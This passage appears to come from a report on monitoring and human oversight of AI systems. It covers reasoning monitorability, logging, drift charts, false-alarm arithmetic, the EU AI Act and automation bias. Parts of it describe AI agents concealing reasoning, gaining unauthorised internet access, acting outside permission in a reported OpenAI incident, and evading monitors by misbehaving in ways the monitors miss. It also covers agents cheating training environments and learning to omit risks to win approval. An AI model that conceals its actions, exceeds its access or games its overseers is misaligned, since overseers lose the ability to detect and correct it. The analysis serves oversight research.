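Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A sceptic could object that there is little to protect, because written reasoning was never a reliable account of what a model does. Chen's results support this objection, and Korbak and colleagues concede much of it. They accept that a chain of thought can look innocent while the harmful reasoning happens in activations, that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and that more advanced models may learn to avoid detection. They also warn that monitoring could create a false sense of safety.

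The usefulness of reading a model's reasoning depends on whether people want to find bad runs or confirm that a particular run is good. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs, and a monitor reading its reasoning catches 25 of those, about the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its hints, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900. The monitor would flag 124 runs, and a fifth of them would be bad, compared with 1% of runs picked at random. But 0.76% of the unflagged runs would also be bad, which is not much lower than the 1% among all runs, so a clean chain of thought would be almost no reason to trust a particular run.

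The same poor monitor could be quite good at revealing a recurring fault. If the model misbehaves in the same way ten times and the monitor has an independent 25% chance of catching each instance, the chance that it catches at least one is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

A developer could then investigate and fix the cause. This fails if the model consistently leaves something out of its reasoning, as Chen's trained models nearly always did, because ten chances to catch the omission are then no better than one. The sceptics are therefore right that a company shouldn't treat clean reasoning as proof of good behaviour. But the text is still worth keeping, because it has revealed faults that monitors of actions missed.

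Protecting monitorability could mean giving up gains in alignment. Korbak and colleagues think it is plausible, though far from clear, that training a model on its reasoning steps could substantially improve its alignment. They would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment. That trade is reasonable in principle, but the developer would need to know that the gain was real. Google's accident shows why this might be hard, because the reasoning would look better whether the model had improved or had only stopped writing down its faults.

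### Proposed repairs

The simplest protection is to hide the reasoning from anyone who might create pressure to change it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the full text from users, mainly for this reason but also to stop competitors from training on it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the case for hiding it. Users who can read the reasoning can report problems, but a company whose customers read it will also want it to look safe, and may start training the model to produce reasoning that does.

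However, keeping the reasoning secret makes outsiders dependent on the company. During AISI's tests of Astra, OpenAI's service didn't consistently provide even summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead. A company could give auditors the full text without making it public, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo read Astra's reasoning for two days.

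Developers can also choose models that write more. Since much of Astra's decline came from short or empty reasoning, running it at a higher reasoning setting would recover some of the loss, but answers would be slower and more expensive. This would help less in cases like the health questions, where long reasoning still left out what had influenced the answer. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training, though this means giving up whatever the model has gained since then.

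Better monitors could extract more information from the text that remains. Korbak and colleagues propose using reasoning models as monitors, letting them question the agent, and training them against agents that try to hide misbehaviour. Pachocki suggests combining the text with evidence from activations, and also using "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct in a separate statement. OpenAI hasn't shown that any combination of these methods can replace what it is losing. It says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't specify that limit.

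All of these repairs require repeated measurement, because the signal can weaken between versions and even during a single training run. A test on an early checkpoint of Astra would have underestimated how much control the finished model had over its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results with each new model, for as long as the tests remain useful. The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro supports their proposal. According to Cheng, people didn't know then how much control the model had over its reasoning, because the test didn't exist yet.

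## Monitoring behaviour in use

Organisations can also monitor what a system does, whether or not it writes out its reasoning. They need records of its actions, and somebody has to spot trouble in the records early enough to act.

### From log entry to investigation

A log is a record that software writes automatically while a system runs. For an AI that reads scans, a useful entry holds the scan, the report, the time, the version of the weights and any change the radiologist made. An agent needs a longer log because it may take hundreds of steps before it delivers anything. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods by what they capture. Logs can include each use of a model or tool, its input and result, messages between agents, any stated reasoning, and the agent's permissions.

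Wang and colleagues warn that even a detailed log may not be enough evidence. For example, a log might record that an agent deleted a folder, with the exact time and command. If it doesn't include the agent's permissions, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the deletion was a fault.

Engineers can collect these records inside the agent's own software or at the boundary where it contacts other systems, such as a database. Logging inside the software captures more, including plans and intermediate results, but an agent that can alter its own files is less able to alter a record that the database keeps.

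Large systems often run across many computers, each with its own log. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this fragmentation among the obstacles to monitoring. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Privacy is another obstacle, because logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

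A program checks new entries against a rule, or passes them to an AI model, and sends an alert when something looks wrong. The rule may be as simple as flagging any contact with a computer outside the company. Someone then has to check whether the problem is real, look for other cases with the same cause, and decide whether to correct one output, halt the system or retrain it. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly.

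A lack of alerts can mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitoring has stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking dangerous requests and stopped the system from recording the requests they flagged. To find out what it had missed, the company had to have its model Claude Sonnet 5 read the raw transcripts. The model marked 1,197 as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. A company can guard against such failures by regularly sending a harmless test case through the system and checking that the alert reaches whoever is on duty.

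### Testing for drift

Some faults don't show up in any single entry. If 5% of a hospital's AI reports have always been wrong, the staff learn nothing new from one more wrong report, but they do from a rise to 9%. Gaube and colleagues call the search for such changes systemic oversight. It uses data from days or weeks of operation to fix the system rather than individual reports.

The hospital has to distinguish a real rise from bad luck. One way is a control chart, which the physicist Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s to show when a factory process had changed. It belongs to a family of methods called statistical process control, which Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) used in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* to follow a model that predicts the results of blood cultures. If $\bar p$ is the share of errors while the system was working well,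 and $n$ new cases arrive each month, the chart signals a change when a month's share falls outside

$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the share would vary by chance.

Suppose biopsies used to contradict 5% of the AI's reports, and 400 biopsy results come back each month. The limits are about 1.7% and 8.3%. A month with 30 contradicted reports (7.5%) is within the limits and could be due to chance, but 36 (9%) would trigger an alert. If nothing has changed, the chart gives a false alarm in roughly 3 months out of 1,000.

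Setting the chart to give so few false alarms also makes it slow. If the true error rate rose from 5% to 8%, the chart would signal in only about four months out of ten, so the hospital would wait two and a half months on average for a signal. Frequent updates make this much worse. A version in use for a single day would get about 13 biopsy results, and at least 4 of them would have to contradict the AI before the chart signalled, although the formula is only rough for such small numbers.

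With a great deal of data, the chart is instead too sensitive. Given 100,000 results a month, it would signal at 5.3%, a change that might make no practical difference to patients. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* makes the same point about drift tests generally, and adds that the acceptable amount of error probably varies with the use. Doctors therefore have to decide how large a decline would matter, because the test can't determine that.

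A hospital may also have too few correct answers to check the reports against. Rao and colleagues found that after deployment, correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose scans look suspicious, so the chart would show the AI's false alarms much sooner than the tumours it missed.

Inputs are available at once, and the same chart works for them. If children normally account for 10% of 900 scans a week, the limits are 7% and 13%. A week with 16% would trigger an alert, perhaps because a nearby children's hospital had closed. Whether accuracy has suffered is a different matter. With $s$ for each group's share of the scans and $e$ for its error rate, the overall error rate is

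$$E = s_{\text{adults}}\,e_{\text{adults}} + s_{\text{children}}\,e_{\text{children}}$$

If the AI is wrong for 4% of both groups, the overall error rate $E$ stays at 4% whatever the mix. If it is wrong for 10% of children and 4% of the other group, a larger share of children raises $E$ from 4.6% to about 5%. If children's scans are easier to read, $E$ falls instead.

Accuracy can also drop while the inputs look the same. If pathologists narrowed their definition of cancer, some of the correct answers would change even though the scans stayed the same. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect monitoring, such as tracking inputs, can miss drift that matters to patients. Input checks are still good at catching changes in how staff record data. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, looked for these changes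 by tracking missing and delayed inputs.

### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, began to produce more alerts. According to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, the extra alerts probably disrupted care or wasted emergency teams' time. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because of false alerts. COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a fever that would once have suggested sepsis now often had another cause.

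The hospital caught this decline because the model produced extra alerts, which staff could notice before anyone had calculated an error rate. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss more cases of sepsis, there would have been fewer alerts, and the hospital would have had to compare them with patients' later diagnoses to find the problem.

### How many cases to check by hand

People can find faults that no rule anticipates by reading a random sample of what the system did. The sample comes from real use, so it can include the new scanners and odd requests that testers didn't think of before release. As in the earlier calculation for clean tests, if a share $p$ of actions is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one fault in $n$ random reviews is $1-(1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 actions therefore takes about 3,000 reviews. At five minutes each, they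 would take one person 250 hours, or about 31 working days.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only half, they need about 6,000 reviews. For a fault that occurs in 1 of 100,000 actions, they need about 300,000 even if they recognise every fault. Few organisations could afford that many, so it makes sense to sample dangerous actions more heavily. A bank might have people check every large payment its agent makes but only a few of its emails.

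Sampling is also much better at revealing that a type of fault exists than at stopping it. If a system takes a million actions a day and 1,000 of them are faulty, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three faulty actions. The rest would go ahead unless the reviewers found a common cause and somebody fixed it.

Frequent updates weaken sampling too. A team that reads 300 actions a day needs ten days to read 3,000. If the system changes four times a day, the team reads 75 actions from each version and has only a 7% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault that occurs only in that version. Reviewers can combine samples from several versions, but only to look for faults that those versions share.

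### The cost of false alarms

An automatic monitor can check every action, so it can catch individual faults that a sample would miss. But because faults are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Let $d$ be the share of faults it detects and $f$ the share of good actions it wrongly flags. The proportion of its alerts that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 0.1% of a million daily actions are faulty, and the monitor detects 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the good actions. It flags 900 of the 1,000 faults, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 good actions. That makes 10,890 alerts, of which about 8% are real faults. At five minutes per alert, the organisation would need about 113 people working eight hours a day just to review them.

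The table shows what some improvements would achieve. In the last row, a second monitor rereads the alerts, keeping 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.

| Monitor | Alerts a day | Share real | Working days to review | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10,890 | 8% | 113 | 100 |
| Detects 99% of faults | 10,980 | 9% | 114 | 10 |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1% | 1,899 | 47% | 20 | 100 |
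| With a second monitor | about 1,310 | 62% | 14 | 190 |

Better detection catches more faults but barely affects the workload, because nearly all of the work comes from false alarms. The second monitor reduces the work by almost nine-tenths but nearly doubles the number of missed faults. An organisation with 14 reviewers might still be right to use it, since most of the alerts would otherwise go unread.

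Anthropic ran into this problem while monitoring its training. The company trains models in simulated tasks called environments, and automated monitors flag those that a model could cheat on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people had to judge each flagged environment, and that by spring 2026 faulty ones were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some correct flags, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Reviewers who get eleven false alerts for every real one, as in the example, could easily make the same mistake.

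### Using AI to read the logs

Companies use AI to read logs because they have far more text than people could read. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet during security evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading them all at five minutes each would have taken people about five million working days. The company flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which would still have taken nearly 96,000 working days at the same rate. It used its own models and interpretability tools to work out what had happened.

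The accuracy of such readers depends heavily on what they are given to read. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, so that the right answer was always known. An AI judge with 14 billion weights first read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean runs just as often, because these faults left the reply unchanged and the judge read the same text in both cases.

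Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on clean runs from the rate on faulty ones, which here gives zero. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. That is an impressive improvement, although the faults were artificial and each affected only one step. Zero flags in 100 clean runs is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, or as many as 36,000 false alerts in a million clean runs.

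In a real product, people may still not learn of a fault that the AI detects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic check that could fail a conversation failed none of 100 generated conversations, while people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. Faults in the study included items in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered.

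The AI judge had often recorded such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the automatic check didn't use those notes and responded only when the agent failed to reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. The judge also had only three headings for its scores, and it put 113 of the 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". Zhang and colleagues conclude that automated judging can't replace human review. For this one product, though, engineers could have caught many of the faults by connecting the notes to the check.

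People still decide what counts as a fault, whether an alert is real and what to do about it. They also need to review actions the AI did not flag. In the earlier example, the first monitor misses 100 faults among about 989,000 unflagged actions, or 1 in 9,900. Reviewers would need to read nearly 30,000 of these actions for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

Planting faults and counting how many the monitor catches takes less work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic do this for the monitors that read transcripts of their internal agents' work. It argues that outsiders can't judge the monitoring from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the planted transcripts, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and it doesn't report how many reach a human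 reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. How well a monitor catches planted faults is also a poor guide to how well it catches real ones, unless the planted faults resemble the real ones.

### Finding out too late

Much of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so GovAI wants companies to publish how long they take to detect an attack. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's search took place in January 2026, and the company didn't discover it until August. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, unauthorised activity began in May and OpenAI didn't detect it until mid-July. However, Axios' *AI's agent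 containment problem is getting harder* reports that OpenAI's teams had spotted signs of unexpected actions as early as May.

If both accounts are right, the delay came at least partly from what happened after people noticed something odd. Somebody needed to connect the signs and have the authority to investigate, and a better detector would not have met that need.

People who investigate an incident afterwards also depend on AI. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI to study more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read them, including one that had taken part in the incident. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that the researchers don't believe this agent deceived them but have no way to confirm that.

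Monitoring can work faster when the forbidden action is easy to define. Anthropic has built a detector that catches a model's attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But when a monitor blocks actions, every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. At the error rates in the earlier example, such a monitor would stop almost 10,000 legitimate actions a day.

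The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 independent experts, examined the OpenAI incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It found that stopping the incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep agents under control, and concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The immediate lesson it draws is that the company overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Safeguards designed today might then fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

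That is a strong claim to draw largely from one incident, even though the panel also considered wider research. The full brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is and makes no recommendations. But concealment is a serious concern for monitoring, because a 90% detection rate is useful only if the faults in real use resemble those in the test. An agent that knew which faults the monitor detects could misbehave in other ways, while the company continued to measure 90% on its planted faults. Random human checks are harder to plan around, since the agent can't know which actions people will read, but the reviewer still has to recognise a fault the agent has disguised.

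## What human reviewers are asked to do and what they can do

Alerts, random checks and override buttons all depend on a person who recognises a fault and acts on it. European law will soon require organisations to appoint such a person for the riskiest systems. Psychologists have studied this kind of job since the Second World War, and many of their findings are discouraging.

### What the AI Act requires

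Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically. She must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. For example, a radiologist would need to know that the AI does badly on children's scans and what a tumour score of 0.7 means.

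For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. In practice the figure would probably be higher, because two faces that look alike to one person tend to look alike to the other.

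Article 26 covers the deployer, here the hospital. According to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), the hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties cover much of the four conditions of control, particularly the power and knowledge to act. But neither article limits how many cases a reviewer may have to check in an hour or sets the share of errors she must catch.

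These duties do not apply yet. Under the postponement described earlier, they begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU's amending regulation did not change the wording of the two articles, but it weakened some of the rules around them. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. The European Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to Annex I products where other EU law protects people at least as well.

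Systems already on the market when the rules take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This could matter a great deal for systems that keep learning, because it isn't obvious when many small updates add up to a significant change in design.

Hospitals that want to prepare have little official guidance on the details. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the others.

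### Three layers of oversight

One radiologist can't do all of this. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, and illustrate them with an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding.

In the real-time layer, a radiologist sees that the tool has missed a haemorrhage and corrects that patient's report. The systemic layer includes the search for drift described earlier, which clinical safety officers do here by following the tool's results on a dashboard. If the tool often fails for some group of patients, a committee can stop using it for them, or the developer can retrain it. The compliance layer enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use reports from patients to require the developer to retrain the tool.

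The layers are most useful when they share information. If ten radiologists each correct one missed haemorrhage in an elderly patient, none has much reason to suspect a pattern, but a safety officer who receives all ten corrections does.

More layers can also leave gaps between them. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They tried the framework in four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, and found it helped clarify who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

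The abilities listed in Article 14 mostly suit the real-time layer, where one person judges one output. Most experiments on oversight also concern this layer.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation in industrial plants and aircraft makes the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the difficult ones. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Failures mostly happen in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than the old job did, but the operator gets less practice.

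Watching is also hard, because if a company installs a computer that decides faster or better than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge's operators had learned the work by doing it manually, but she pointed out that the next generation would not have that experience. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

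Experiments on visual search support part of this argument. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, and reported in 2005 that people missed a larger share of the tools when they were rare. Trained airport screeners later showed the same tendency. The last two columns of the table apply Wolfe's percentages to a reviewer who checks 1,000 AI reports.

| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed | Errors in 1,000 reports | Errors missed |
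|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

A better AI therefore makes the reviewer less reliable, but fewer errors still reach patients. Bainbridge's argument implies that hospitals can't rely on the reviewer to catch errors as reliably as she did when they were common, not that hospitals should avoid automation.

This becomes dangerous after a bad update. If a new version is wrong in 10% of reports, a reviewer who is used to 1% may keep missing 30% of the errors until she notices the change. She would then miss 30 errors in every 1,000 reports, ten times as many as before the update.

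### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested automation bias in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received correct recommendations for every case, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

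Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). It was probably wider on the three cases where the second group received wrong advice, because the averages also include three cases where both groups received correct advice.

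The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than they would have done alone. Some of the gap must come from the help the other group received. The trial is still a fairly direct test of Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. These doctors had much more preparation than most users get, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

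Experience seems to help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%.

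### Skill after AI arrives

If experience protects doctors from wrong advice, it matters whether they keep their skills while using AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

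In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret this as a possible loss of skill, but the study didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI. The centres also became busier, with 795 examinations in the data before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards (with and without AI), so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before its introduction. AI of this kind usually raises detection, so something other than lost skill probably changed as well, such as the workload or the mix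 of patients.

The result is still worrying, because a drop this large could mean that patients go home with growths that doctors would previously have removed. Hospitals could cheaply check for a similar drop by recording how well their doctors do without AI before introducing it and at regular intervals afterwards.

### Can overseers stop discrimination?

Lawmakers often expect human overseers to prevent unfair decisions as well as wrong ones. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues tested this expectation for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had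 programmed to be fair.

Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those who worked with the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They also needed clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

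One likely reason is that discrimination can be invisible in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 equally qualified women. A manager who reviews five men and five women would expect it to recommend about three of the men and two of the women. That difference could easily be chance, and each recommendation might look reasonable on its own. Somebody who compares thousands of decisions can see the pattern, so detecting discrimination belongs mainly in Gaube's systemic layer. The experiment also suggests that fixing the AI helps more than relying on its users to resist it.

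### When oversight protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that they assume, without testing it, that people can do what the policies ask of them, and that the evidence suggests they can't. His larger worry was that the policies could help "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Suppose critics object that an algorithm for assessing benefit claims is biased, and the agency defends keeping it by saying that an official makes the final decision. If the official usually follows the algorithm's recommendation, claimants are no better off.

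In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, where a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase suits a remotely controlled robot, which sends sensor data to a person and receives commands in return. But people also say a colleague is "in the loop" when he is only kept informed. A company can therefore advertise a human in the loop without making clear whether that person controls anything.

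Such vagueness can be legally advantageous, because some GDPR rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. As Wilson and colleagues point out, a decision with some human involvement may fall outside them. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank employee's sign-off alone would then not remove the customer's rights.

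Green and Wilson are right that an organisation shouldn't treat a reviewer's presence as evidence of safety. But in the Vaccaro meta-analysis described earlier, people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people were more accurate than the AI. A good reviewer can be a safeguard in such work, so the organisation needs to find out whether its own reviewers are good.

When a system fails, its human reviewers can be blamed for something they had little control over. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he shields the technology and its makers from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot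 switched off, and the pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Elish argued that blaming pilot error hides how automation had left the pilots unprepared.

A crash in Arizona in 2018 is harder to judge. An Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road while its safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked if she had been watching. But US investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation, and blaming only the driver would leave that problem in place for the next one.

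### Approvals that train the agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and put it more strongly, saying that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent have to pursue their own goals while checking plans, tool calls and results that arrive faster than they can read them, so they take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

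Some of this evidence is thin. Much of it comes from self-reports or short studies of people who used AI to write or solve problems, not to oversee an agent. The doctors in the colonoscopy study also used AI to help with their own work. It seems plausible that overseeing agents also erodes skill, but long-term studies are needed to confirm it.

The paper's more original point is that people's approval, which developers often use as a sign that an agent did well, can become less reliable when agents are trained on it. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of plans with a smooth, confident summary but only 70% of equally good plans whose summary mentions a risk. Training on these approvals would teach the agent to stop mentioning risks. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals would be a worse guide for the next round of training. This could happen without anyone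 intending it, and the approval rate would rise throughout.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are supposed to authorise, which requires following a plan while it is under way. This distinction is fair, though people may still get better at the job with time. However, an update can change the agent's behaviour just as they have learned it.

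### Which remedies have been tested

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies that developers and employers could use, including enforced breaks and prompts for reviewers to say what evidence would change their minds. They don't test any of these remedies, but researchers have tried several in other work.

Planted errors have the longest track record. Software at many airports inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards whether the threat was real. This shows which screeners miss threats, and it may also make threats seem less rare. In an experiment published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and every answer received feedback. The volunteers then missed fewer targets when these became rare again.

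A hospital could use the same method to estimate how many real errors get past a reviewer. If she catches $c$ of $n$ planted errors and also corrects $r$ real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

$$\hat N = \frac{r\,n}{c}$$

Suppose the hospital plants 40 errors in a month and she catches 28, or 70%. If she also corrects 14 real errors, there were probably about 20, and she missed about six. With only 40 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, so she could have missed between 3 and 12 real errors. The software must remove any planted error she misses before the report reaches the patient's doctor.

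This measurement can remain useful after an update because it mainly tests the reviewer. But planted errors have to resemble real ones, so the hospital needs new planted errors if the updated AI makes different kinds of mistakes.

There is also good evidence that breaks help people stay attentive. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed many more after the first half-hour. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance stayed steady. This supports rotating people through monitoring work, although a pointer is much simpler to monitor than an agent's log.

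Protected time is harder to assess because no one has established how long a proper review of an AI's output takes. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which people had about 15 seconds per answer, and their findings suggest that how people spend the time matters too. Participants preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or to work out where the AI was weak and look there. The researchers turned these ideas into twelve considerations for designing reviewers' software, but didn't test whether the resulting designs help reviewers catch more errors.

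The evidence on practising without AI is mixed. Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they rarely used them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. If reviewers are similar, they should practise making judgements, not just operating the equipment. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that much ordinary practice was not enough to prevent the fall.

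Employers can also measure reviewers' behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. A falling rate of disagreement could mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewer has stopped thinking, and planting errors for the reviewer to find would help to tell which. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people can learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that her employer tracks reading time can leave the report open without reading it.

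In the meal experiment described earlier, overreliance fell when people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's answer. There is much less evidence for changing incentives in AI oversight, such as by dropping quotas or keeping reviewers independent of anyone who benefits from an approval. Both are sensible, and dropping a quota may help more than any training course if the quota is why people approve too quickly.

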